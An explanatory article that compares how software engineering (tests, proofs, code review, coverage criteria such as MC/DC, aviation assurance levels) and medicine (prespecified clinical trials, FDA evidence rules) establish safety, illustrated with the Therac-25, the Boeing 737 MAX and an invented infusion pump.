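# Evidence that software and AI systems are safe: testing, proof and code review compared with clinical trials

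## What counts as evidence in software engineering and in medicine

Safety evidence is the tests, analyses, records and experiments that a developer presents to show that a product will not do unacceptable harm in use. Software engineers accept a system mainly on the basis of tests, mathematical proofs, code review (in which someone other than the author reads the code) and records of past operation. In medicine, the main evidence for accepting a treatment comes from controlled trials, which compare people who receive the treatment with people who do not, under a procedure that the investigators fix in advance.

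A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is software that its developers can copy, rerun and test like any other program. But its behaviour comes from training on large amounts of text, not from rules written by a programmer, and nobody can fully explain why it gives one answer and not another. In that respect it is more like a drug. Whether the criteria for evidence used in software engineering or medicine suit such a system depends on the problems those criteria were meant to solve.

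### Claims, specifications and oracles

A claim is a statement about a system that evidence is meant to support. For example, "This infusion pump never exceeds the dose limit" is a claim about a hospital device that delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. In the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of US experts argued that calling a system "dependable" has no useful meaning until its developers state what the system should achieve and in what environment.

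A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. Verification is checking, by testing or proof, that the system meets its specification, and validation is checking that the specified system does what its users and patients need. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates both drugs and medical devices, draws much the same distinction for makers of device software in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), where validation includes confirmation that "software specifications conform to user needs and intended uses". The agency also warns that many textbooks use the two words interchangeably, so a buyer who reads that a product is "validated" should find out which check the supplier made.

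An accident at Warsaw airport in 1993 shows how a system can pass one check and fail the other. The MIT computer scientist Daniel Jackson gives a simplified account in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*. An Airbus A320 had an interlock to stop the pilot from using reverse thrust in the air. Its software was required to disable reverse thrust unless it was receiving pulses from turning wheels. The aircraft aquaplaned on a wet runway, so the wheels did not turn, the software kept reverse thrust off, and the aircraft overran the runway. The program met its specification, but whoever wrote the specification had assumed that an aircraft is on the ground exactly when its wheels are turning.

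The National Research Council committee thought this pattern typical. It attributed by far the largest class of software failures to mistakes in finding out and recording what the system should do, the second largest to poor design for human users, and only a tiny proportion to code that departs from its specification. This ranking is expert judgement because, as the committee complained, hardly anyone collects data on software failures. Leveson (2017) came to a similar view in *The Therac-25* after thirty years of helping to investigate accidents and reading accident reports.

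Testing also needs a way to tell which output is right, which testers call a test oracle. For a pump's stop rule, the oracle may be a table that lists whether the pump should stop in each situation. In a 1981 passage reproduced on the software-testing site DevelopSense, William Howden also counted hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal descriptions of requirements as oracles. Many programs have no readily available oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour as a bottleneck in automating tests, since without an automatic oracle a person has to judge each output.

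### Evidence about the product and evidence about the process

Jackson sorts the evidence for software into direct and indirect. Direct evidence is about the product, such as test results, a proof, or an analysis of the code that will run in the pump. Indirect evidence is about the process that made the product, such as records that the programmers followed a coding standard and held the reviews it requires. Process evidence supports a safety claim only if the process yields safe software, and Jackson knows of no practice that has been shown to do so. As a warning, he cites a radiation therapy machine in Panama that had FDA certification and gave patients fatal overdoses in 2001. The National Research Council committee agreed, and called claims of extraordinary dependability that rest on process "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible".

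Both sources would keep process evidence. Somebody has to show that the software in the delivered pump is the software the testers examined, and the committee accepted that this part of the argument will rest on records of how the developer worked. Similarly, a drug trial gives evidence about the product, while factory inspections help to show that the tablets in the pharmacy match those in the trial. Regulators also need evidence of how the investigators ran the trial, because without it they have little reason to believe the result.

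### Why the two fields ask different questions

Copies of a program are identical and do not wear out, as the FDA points out, so the vast majority of software problems come from mistakes in design and development. When the conditions that trigger a fault recur, the failure recurs in every copy. A program follows different series of commands for different inputs, and a defect on a path it rarely takes can stay hidden until long after the product has reached the market. A correct response to one input is also poor evidence that the program will respond correctly to a slightly different one, because software is not continuous, in Jackson's phrase.

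Software engineers ask whether there is any condition under which the system does what it must never do. One such case refutes the claim that the system is safe. Once engineers can reproduce the failure, they can usually trace its cause and change the code, although the change can introduce new defects. The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of these, a change made after the software's first release had introduced the defect.

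In medicine, the same dose of a drug can help one patient and do nothing for the next, some patients recover without it, and often nobody fully knows how it works. A doctor who sees a patient improve cannot observe how that patient would have fared untreated, so medicine has no oracle for the individual case. Investigators instead compare groups of patients, usually assigned at random, to see whether outcomes differ on average. A single death or recovery in the treated group does not show whether the drug saves lives.

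US law requires that qualified experts be able to conclude that "the drug will have the effect it purports or is represented to have", according to the text quoted in Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). The statute does not require them to know why. Knowledge of the mechanism still helps, and *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) lists it among the kinds of evidence that can back up a single trial.

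The contrast has limits. Hospitals use a pump differently from day to day, so even a perfectly repeatable fault appears at some frequency, and engineers do try to estimate failure rates. But engineers can also open the product and read how it works, which drug investigators mostly cannot do.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe, Canada and other countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Under the 1938 US drug law, a manufacturer could start selling a new drug if FDA did not act within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused the application for thalidomide because the safety data were insufficient and the evidence was more anecdotal than clinical. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris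 Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports that the company that applied had already distributed the drug to 1,200 US physicians without FDA's knowledge. About 20,000 Americans took it, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, and FDA links the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the US.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which President Kennedy signed on 10 October 1962, required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective before selling it, using "adequate and well-controlled" clinical studies by qualified experts. Manufacturers also had to report serious side effects once the drug was on sale. A drug could no longer be sold just because FDA had not objected to it. FDA also had to re-examine the drugs it had approved on safety alone between 1938 and 1962.

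The thalidomide disaster was about safety, although it led to a law about efficacy, partly because the bill was older than the disaster. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and extravagant advertising since 1959, and he reintroduced his legislation with provisions that FDA had drafted in response to thalidomide. The demands for safety and efficacy also belong together, because nearly every drug carries some risk, and a regulator cannot judge whether the risk is worth taking without knowing how large the benefit is.

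Regulators long read the statute as requiring two such trials. In 1997 Congress explicitly allowed FDA to accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 Prasad and Makary, who then led the agency, announced that one trial would be the default. Mondaq reports that FDA's revised draft guidance of June 2026 does not explicitly endorse that default, so the question remains unsettled.

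### The Therac-25

The best-known software failure in medicine involved the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Eleven machines were in service in the US and Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official investigation took place. Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, from lawsuits and the files of government agencies.

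AECL had evidence that the machine was safe. Its March 1983 safety analysis gave a probability of one in a hundred billion that the computer would select the wrong beam energy, but no justification for the number. The analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining errors out of the calculation. A quality assurance manager told hospital users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. The machine also had an operating record, having treated more than 500 patients over two years at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler before its first serious accident there.

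On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler was preparing to give a patient 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). She typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, moved the cursor up to correct it, and pressed return through the remaining fields. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped, showing the message "Malfunction 54" and an underdose. She pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did when the machine paused. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months after the treatment.

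Engineers from AECL tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the message. The centre put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could reproduce Malfunction 54 at will. Leveson and Turner report that fast editing triggered it. One part of the program set the beam's parameters from the first entry and missed a correction made after it had moved on. Another part, running at the same time, positioned the turntable according to the corrected entry. The software apparently had no check that the two agreed. The 500 uneventful treatments were evidence of safety, but presumably only for patients whose data nobody had edited that fast.

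An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same error, but separate hardware circuits kept the beam off, so the error only blew fuses. AECL left such safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied largely on software instead. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the software alone, and that fixing each flaw as it turned up did not make the Therac-25 safe.

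They also report that the FDA afterwards extended its procedures and guidelines to cover software. In 1992 the aviation industry published DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software. A US regulation that took effect in June 1997 required medical device makers to validate their software, and since February 2026 its successor has incorporated the international quality standard ISO 13485. Jackson thinks such rules still rely mainly on process and testing. The National Research Council committee thought that much of DO-178B's benefit might come from the careful safety culture it encourages. In 2017 Leveson called the regulation of medical device software weak.

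### Who accepts the evidence

Before a drug can be sold, a public authority decides whether the evidence for it is sufficient. In the US, the FDA does this by reviewing trials, which usually run in increasingly large phases. Who judges the evidence for software depends on how the software is used. Developers and customers judge most programs, while aviation authorities judge the software in aircraft. The maker of a medical device is responsible for all the software in it, including parts bought from others, and must have records ready for FDA reviewers and inspectors. The FDA expects more evidence where a failure could do more harm. Many standards express this grading as an assurance level.

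In principle, the burden of proof lies with the developer. The National Research Council committee wanted regulators to treat software as "guilty until proven innocent". Jackson adds that whoever judges the evidence should be independent of both the developer and the customer, and that checking the argument should take much less effort than building it. The Therac-25 shows what can happen when people who must rely on a machine cannot see the evidence. In February 1986, AECL wrote to a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that its machine could not have caused a patient's injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Five months earlier, the company had modified that same machine because of an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario.

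### An infusion pump with four faults

An invented infusion pump makes it possible to compare the kinds of evidence on one product. The pump must stop if (A and B) or C, where

- A = the programmed rate is above the drug's limit,
- B = there is no confirmed override,
- C = there is a sensor fault.

A nurse who has good reason to exceed the limit can confirm an override, which makes B false. A sensor fault stops the pump regardless of the other conditions. The three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations, and the rule requires a stop in five of them. The pump has four planted faults.

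1. **The exclusive-or fault.** The programmer used exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two sides is true, in place of "or". The code gives the wrong answer in one combination out of eight. If the rate is above the limit, nobody has confirmed an override and the sensor fails as well, the pump keeps running.
2. **The unit fault.** The requirement states the drug's limit in the wrong unit. The pharmacist's limit is 10 milligrams an hour, and the requirement reads 10 millilitres an hour. Each millilitre of the solution holds 5 milligrams, so the pump accepts up to 50 milligrams an hour before A becomes true. The code follows the requirement exactly.
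3. **The timing fault.** Two parts of the program run side by side. If a stop request arrives in the few thousandths of a second during which the other part is saving a new rate, the new data overwrite the request and the pump misses the stop.
4. **The override fault.** The alarm sounds so often that nurses confirm the override as a matter of routine. Patients on this pump receive as many overdoses as patients on a pump without the alarm, so they gain nothing from it.

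The National Research Council committee would call the last one a fault of the pump, because it counted the people who operate a system among the system's components. Some engineers would disagree. If a system is safe only when its operators act in a certain way, the committee wanted the evidence to include an estimate of how likely they are to do so.

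## Stating the claim and the strength of evidence it needs

Engineers and trial investigators both try to decide how much evidence is enough before they see any results. A developer who decides later can stop testing as soon as the results look good, or choose whichever claim the results support. Software standards mostly require more work where a failure could do more harm. Medical investigators write down one main question, how they will answer it, and what chance of error they will accept.

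### Assurance levels in aviation

Aviation authorities approve airliner software mainly under DO-178C, which succeeded DO-178B at the end of 2011. According to LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, a companion standard, ARP4754B, requires developers to analyse hazards before they develop the system. They assess how the failure of each function would affect the aircraft and the people in it. The severity of the worst effect determines the software's level, from A to E.

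| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 or 33 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some on board, or a crew much less able to fly the aircraft | 69 | 18 or 21 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 or 8 |
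| D | Minor: a slightly smaller margin or slightly heavier workload | 26 | 2 or 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developer must show, for example that the source code complies with the detailed design. Independence means that someone other than the author does the checking. In published counts for levels A to C, Ansys, an engineering software company, lists three fewer independent checks at each level than Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, so the differences between levels are the same in both counts.

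*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, goes through the standard level by level. At Level D, the developer mainly has to show that the software's requirements follow from those of the whole system, and that the finished program meets them. Level C adds the detailed design and the source code, and the tests must run every statement. Level B adds only seven objectives, but thirteen more objectives need independence, meaning a check by someone other than the person who did the work. Level A adds two objectives. One is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Much of what Levels A and B add is independent checking. From Level C to Level A, the list of objectives grows by 9 and the number that need an independent check grows by 25.

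DO-178C describes suitable activities for meeting its objectives, but an applicant may propose others if the authority agrees. Applicants have less freedom over the objectives themselves. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European regulator's guidance, tells applicants who use the standard to satisfy all the objectives for their level.

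DO-178C sets 62 objectives for Level C and 71 for Level A. Holloway and Graydon searched the standard and its supporting documents for reasons why meeting these objectives is enough, and in many places they found none. They had to write into their reconstruction that meeting the objectives is sufficient because the standard treats it as sufficient. The committee that revised the standard had planned to record a rationale for each objective. According to Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, it did so, but too late to help settle debates about the revision. The committee also worked "without raising the bar", since it saw no need to make compliance harder. The numbers in the table therefore look like a professional consensus that has held up in use. Neither work describes a measured relation between the number of objectives and the number of accidents.

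### The hazard rating of the Boeing 737 MAX

DO-178C takes as given the software level, which comes from the hazard analysis, and the requirements for the whole system. Holloway and Graydon list this reliance first among their observations on whether the standard is adequate. If the hazard analysis is wrong, a developer can meet every objective and still prepare the wrong amount of evidence.

The best-known case is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight control software included a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic. The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, using a procedure they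 already knew. Boeing tested unintended activations in a simulator but did not simulate a failed sensor, which could cause them and would also have set off several other cockpit warnings.

False sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both crews lost control, and everyone on board died.

More testing of the code would probably not have prevented the accidents, because MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do. A more severe failure rating might have prevented them. Under US aviation guidance, the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely the failure must be. Rapita Systems gives the limits as one in a billion for a catastrophic failure and one in 100,000 for a major one, so the major rating allowed a failure to be 10,000 times as likely as the catastrophic rating would have. Under the stricter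 limit, engineers would have found it much harder to defend a design in which one faulty sensor could activate MCAS.

The assumption about pilots was also a claim about human behaviour. Boeing could have tested it by putting ordinary crews in a simulator, failing the sensor without warning them, and timing their response.

### Levels in other standards

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, grades individual safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. Each of its four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, corresponds to a band of tolerable failure rates ten times stricter than the one below it. Engineers can often estimate failure rates for hardware from records of how components wear out. They can't do this for software, so the standard recommends techniques for each level instead. At SIL 4, for example, it highly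 recommends MC/DC. Whether a program written with those techniques achieves the required failure rate is again a matter of judgement.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1, at which evaluators test the product's functions, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. The levels measure how closely evaluators examined the product, not how much damage a failure would do. Evaluators assess the product against the security claims made for it, so a buyer who sees a high EAL still has to read those claims.

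### What investigators fix before a trial

Drug developers usually test a drug in phases. In phase I they give it to a few people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what doses are tolerable. Phase II looks for signs of an effect in patients and helps to choose the dose. Phase III trials are the large comparisons on which approval usually depends, and phase IV studies follow the drug once it is on sale. The standard of evidence should be clear before phase III starts. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a revised draft guidance, tells developers to discuss their approach with the agency no later than a meeting at the end of phase II.

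In a clinical trial's protocol, investigators write down whom they will enrol, what they will do and how they will analyse the results. The international checklist SPIRIT 2025 lists what a protocol should contain. Three parts of the protocol determine what the trial can prove.

**The primary endpoint** is the outcome that determines whether the trial succeeds. FDA prefers one that describes how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". It accepts a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory measurement, if there is scientific evidence that a drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on patients.

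**The estimand** is a precise definition of the effect that the investigators want to estimate. "Does the drug lower the risk of a stroke?" is not precise enough, because some patients will stop taking the drug when it makes them sick. The investigators could be asking about the drug's effect on everyone who was prescribed it, or its effect if everyone kept taking it. The two questions can have different answers, and only the investigators can say which one they meant.

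**The significance level** is the maximum allowed chance that a drug with no effect will appear to work. It is usually 0.025, or 2.5%, for a one-sided test.

The chance that a successful drug is useless differs from that figure because it also depends on how many of the drugs that reach such trials work. If 10 out of 100 work, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works, about nine working drugs and two of the other 90 will succeed, so one success in five is false. If 50 of the 100 work, only about one success in 37 is false. FDA likewise warns that a single trial at 0.025 may not give enough protection against a false positive when there was little reason to expect the drug to work, and says it may ask for a stricter level.

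### Whether one trial has replaced two

FDA's regulations define what the law means by an "adequate and well-controlled" investigation. It needs a valid comparison group, a sound way of assigning patients to treatment, measures against bias, a reliable way to assess patients' responses, and a suitable analysis. Under the default that Prasad and Makary announced, one such investigation with confirmatory evidence would be enough.

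The FDA's June 2026 draft describes two ways a developer can succeed with one trial. The first is to add strong confirmatory evidence, generally from related trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. The second is to run a "highly persuasive" trial, which typically means one with an endpoint such as death or irreversible harm, a convincing effect, consistent results across important groups of patients, and few missing data. Evidence from early-phase studies may then be enough to confirm the result. A developer can still run two trials, and a well-run trial that finds no effect can cast doubt on another that found one.

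Lawyers disagree about whether the draft makes one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) says it does. The analysis on Mondaq found no explicit endorsement of a default, but it also reports that the health department, FDA's parent, calls one good late-stage trial with confirmatory evidence generally sufficient "in many cases". The draft is not binding and may be revised, so one trial has not formally replaced two, although FDA now presents it as an ordinary route to approval.

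In practice the change came earlier. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs that FDA approved between 2016 and 2024. From 2017 onwards, the most common number of studies per approval was one. In 2024, 66% of the new molecular entities that FDA's drug centre approved relied on a single trial, according to AgencyIQ figures in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that FDA would probably still want two trials for common diseases. In his view, the announcement meant that FDA would have to explain why it wanted a second trial, whereas developers previously had to argue that one was enough.

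Prasad and Makary defended the policy by arguing that more trials do not help if all of them are badly designed. They are quoted in European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* as saying that a poor comparison group or a dubious endpoint can mislead "even with two, three, or four studies". Deva Puranam, an industry adviser, replied in the same article that a single trial leaves room for an outlier to pass as a breakthrough. A second independent trial protects strongly against Puranam's concern, a chance result, but not against a design mistake that both trials share. In the example with ten working drugs out of 100, requiring two successes cuts the share of passing drugs that don't work from one in five to fewer than one in a hundred, but also loses about one more working drug.

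### Evidence that prespecification matters

The 2.5% limit holds only if the investigators test the one outcome they named. If they measure ten unrelated outcomes of a useless drug and report whichever looks best, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will appear to show a benefit. Prespecifying the outcome removes that choice. If investigators also register the trial and its primary outcome in a public database before the trial starts, outsiders can check that they kept to that outcome.

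In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin looked for the effect of this in large trials of treatments for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. More than half of the trials published before 2000, when investigators did not generally register outcomes in advance, reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Very few of those published after 2000 did. One would expect this drop if earlier investigators had chosen their outcomes after seeing the data. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. For instance, ordinary care for heart disease improved, which left new treatments less room to show a benefit.

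Turner and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), using FDA's reviews of the trials and the journal articles about them. Companies had to submit their trials to FDA whatever the results, and FDA's reviewers judged each one by the outcome the company had specified in advance. Nearly all the trials that FDA considered positive had been published. Most of the others were either unpublished or published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that almost every trial had succeeded, but FDA judged that only about half had. The study covers one class of drug, and it could not establish whether companies had withheld results or journals had rejected them. It also does not show that the drugs fail to work.

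The antidepressant trials did have prespecified outcomes, but readers of the journals could not see them. Registration is meant to fix this, but it works only when somebody compares the registry with the article. The COMPare project at the University of Oxford did this for trials in five leading medical journals and found that most articles had left out prespecified outcomes, added new ones without saying so, or both. Investigators sometimes have a good reason to change an outcome, such as a measurement that proves impractical. The change does little damage if they make it before seeing the results and report it openly. Results are also slow to appear. Kaplan found that posting them took longer, on average, than the legal limit of one year.

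### Severity and error rates

An assurance level specifies how much work the developer must do, but not how likely the resulting judgement is to be wrong. The statistical rules for a clinical trial instead cap one kind of error at a stated rate, and the usual cap is the same for a headache pill as for a cancer drug.

Severity can raise or lower the amount of evidence FDA requires. A drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit. FDA also weighs the seriousness of the disease and the lack of other treatments when it decides whether one trial is enough. A patient with a fatal disease is also in danger without the drug, so waiting for more evidence can lead to deaths. Aviation has no close equivalent, because an airline can usually keep flying the aircraft it already has.

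The fields also treat a failed test differently. Software developers routinely correct a program that fails and run the test again. Most software failures are repeatable, so a pass on the second run is evidence that the correction worked. But an investigator who kept repeating a trial of a useless drug would eventually get a positive result by chance. A software test can also pass by chance when a fault depends on timing, as in the Therac-25.

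### A level and an endpoint for the pump

Makers of medical devices have their own software standard, IEC 62304, but the aviation levels can be used for comparison if their categories are adjusted. In aviation, a failure that kills a few passengers can count as hazardous rather than catastrophic, because the latter usually implies the loss of the aircraft. An infusion pump treats one patient at a time, and a failure to stop can kill that patient, so the stop function belongs at Level A.

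Suppose, however, that the hazard analyst assumes a nurse will hear the alarm and stop the pump by hand. The analyst would then classify the failure as major, and the software would drop to Level C. The developer would no longer have to show MC/DC, and 25 fewer objectives would need an independent check. Boeing made the same kind of assumption about pilots. With the override fault, the assumption about the nurse is false because nurses have learned to confirm the override routinely.

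Even Level A offers little protection against the unit fault. The wrong limit is in the system requirement, which DO-178C takes as given.

A trial of the alarm would compare patients whose pumps have it with patients whose pumps do not. The primary endpoint could be the proportion of patients who receive more than 10 milligrams of the drug in any 60 minutes without a doctor's written order for the higher dose. A pharmacist who does not know which kind of pump a patient had would calculate each dose from the volume delivered and the concentration. Because the endpoint uses the pharmacist's own limit in milligrams, the unit fault does not affect it.

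The estimand should be the difference in that proportion between the two groups, counting every patient, whatever the nurse did when the alarm sounded. If the investigators left out infusions in which a nurse confirmed the override, they would remove the cases in which the alarm had failed, and it could appear to prevent overdoses. A surrogate endpoint, such as the number of warnings per patient, could also mislead them. That number would be high on this pump, and somebody might take it as a sign that the alarm was catching errors.

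## Measuring how thoroughly software has been tested

An infusion pump can receive more combinations of rates, settings and key presses than anyone could try, so testers need a rule for deciding when they have done enough. The usual measure is structural coverage, the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests exercise. Coverage is easy to compute and to write into a contract, but a test can run a faulty line of code and still miss the fault, because the fault needs a different input or because nobody checked the output properly. Developers still often quote coverage as if it measured quality.

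### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the three main criteria in DO-178B, which DO-178C keeps. A decision is a logical expression, such as the pump's stop rule, and its conditions are the simple true-or-false statements inside it. Many engineers call decision coverage "branch coverage", although a decision can also occur where the program does not branch.

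| Criterion | What the tests must do | Levels that require it | Fewest tests for the pump's stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | A, B, C | 1 |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | A, B | 2 |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own | A | 4 |
| All combinations | Try every combination of conditions | None | 8 |

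One test with a failed sensor runs every statement in the stop rule. Adding a second test with nothing wrong makes the decision come out both ways. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had forgotten the dose limit. MC/DC requires a test in which the dose limit alone stops the pump.

Trying every combination would be safer still, but the number of tests doubles with each added condition. A decision with 36 conditions has almost 69 billion combinations, and testing them all at 100 a second would take nearly 22 years. MC/DC usually needs one more test than the number of conditions, here 37.

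### Tests come from the requirements

Under DO-178C, testers use the requirements to write their tests and determine the expected results, then measure how much of the code those tests ran. If some code did not run, the developer has to find out why. The testers may have overlooked part of a requirement, or the programmer may have added something that no requirement mentions. Such an addition could be dangerous, and tests of the requirements alone might never reveal it.

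When tests leave some code unexercised, any extra test must also be written from a requirement rather than from the code, according to the official clarification of DO-178B, which Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce. Tests written from the code cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer never implemented, and testers tend to take whatever the code does as the expected result. Code therefore counts as exercised only if someone has compared its behaviour with the requirement behind it.

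The developer claims that the software meets its requirements and does nothing else. Test coverage of 100% helps to show that the tests behind this claim were thorough, but it is much weaker evidence if somebody wrote the tests to reach 100%.

### MC/DC on the pump's stop rule

The pump must stop if (A and B) or C. Each test in the table has three letters, one each for A, B and C, so TTF means the rate is above the limit, there is no confirmed override, and the sensor works.

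| Test | Rate above limit (A) | No confirmed override (B) | Sensor fault (C) | Required result | Result with the exclusive-or fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Stop | Stop |
| FTF | False | True | False | Run | Run |
| TFF | True | False | False | Run | Run |
| TFT | True | False | True | Stop | Stop |
| TTT | True | True | True | Stop | **Run** |

The first four tests are enough for MC/DC. TTF and FTF differ only in A and have different results, so A alone can change the result. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT for C.

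The faulty code passes all four tests, and a coverage tool would report 100% MC/DC for it. It fails only at TTT. A different choice of four tests would not have helped, because TTT cannot isolate the effect of any condition. If any one of the three becomes false, the pump should still stop. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that only a test with both sides true can distinguish "or" from exclusive-or. They suggest that reviewers consider rejecting sets of tests that lack such a test, although MC/DC does not require one.

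A careful tester might add TTT anyway, and can run all eight combinations for a rule this short. Most decisions are short, even in aircraft software. In the tutorial's count of about 20,000 logical expressions from five pieces of Level A avionics, 96% had three conditions or fewer.

More tests of this kind would not find the unit fault, because their expected results come from the requirement, which contains the mistake. The requirement sets the limit at 10 millilitres an hour, so a good tester tries rates just below, at and just above 10. These tests would catch the error if a programmer had typed 100 instead. But at 9.9 millilitres an hour the pump delivers 49.5 milligrams an hour, almost five times the pharmacist's limit, and the test passes because the requirement allows that rate.

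Tests that satisfy MC/DC can also miss the timing fault, because it depends on when a stop request arrives and MC/DC concerns only the values of the conditions.

### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

Nobody knows how many faults remain in a real program, so researchers often plant some. They make a small change to the code, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and see whether any test fails. They call the altered program a mutant and judge a set of tests by the share of mutants it catches.

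Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, compared coverage with the number of mutants caught in five open-source Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. From the developers' own tests, they drew 31,000 random test suites (sets of tests) in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. When they ignored size, suites with higher coverage caught more mutants, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 would mean that coverage ranks the suites perfectly. But larger suites have higher coverage and also catch more mutants. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was generally low to moderate. It fell to about zero for the date library Joda Time but stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents.

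Stricter criteria did not predict test effectiveness much better than statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage is a useful warning but high coverage is a poor target, and that aviation's MC/DC rule may add expense without improving quality. Their evidence about aviation is weak because they measured a criterion similar to MC/DC on random test suites that rarely reached very high coverage, whereas Level A software must reach full MC/DC with tests written from requirements. They also acknowledge that some earlier studies found a relationship between coverage and effectiveness only at very high coverage.

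Another study at the same conference, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), compared test suites across about 250 Java projects and found that statement coverage predicted the share of mutants caught better than stricter criteria did. Rahul Gopinath, who led that study, and Reid Holmes later worked together on the disagreement in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen et al., 2020). They and their colleagues argue that researchers should not hold the number of tests fixed. Developers don't aim for a set number of tests. When they want higher coverage, they write more tests, and those tests find more faults. Holding the number fixed can therefore remove part of the benefit researchers want to measure.

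They then tried a more realistic comparison on 231 real faults. They picked existing tests at random and kept only those that increased coverage. The resulting suites were more likely to catch the fault than random suites of the same size. Coverage therefore seems useful for choosing which test to add next, even if a coverage percentage is a poor measure of how many faults remain.

### Mutation testing

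Developers can also use mutants to improve their own tests, because a mutant that no test catches points to a specific gap. Suppose the tool changes the exclusive-or in the pump's faulty code to an ordinary "or". All four MC/DC tests still pass, so the tester looks for an input on which the two versions differ and finds TTT. The pump is required to stop on that input. The mutant stops it but the original code keeps it running, so the tester has found the planted fault. But a tester who took the expected result from the original code instead of the requirement would write a test that wrongly requires the pump to keep running.

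Chen and colleagues found that, up to full coverage, choosing tests by coverage worked at least as well as choosing them by mutants. Switching to mutants after that gave the best results of the methods they compared. When they cut a suite down to the tests needed to catch the same mutants, it usually still caught the real fault, but suites cut down to the tests needed for the same coverage lost much of that ability.

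Researchers disagree about how well mutants stand in for real faults. An earlier study of 357 real faults found that the share of mutants a test suite caught predicted whether it would detect a real fault better than statement coverage did. Another found only a weak relationship once it held the number of tests constant. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak result largely to the statistics. In one example, 91% of the suites of a certain size caught the fault, leaving so little variation that even a perfect predictor would have had a correlation of only about 0.56.

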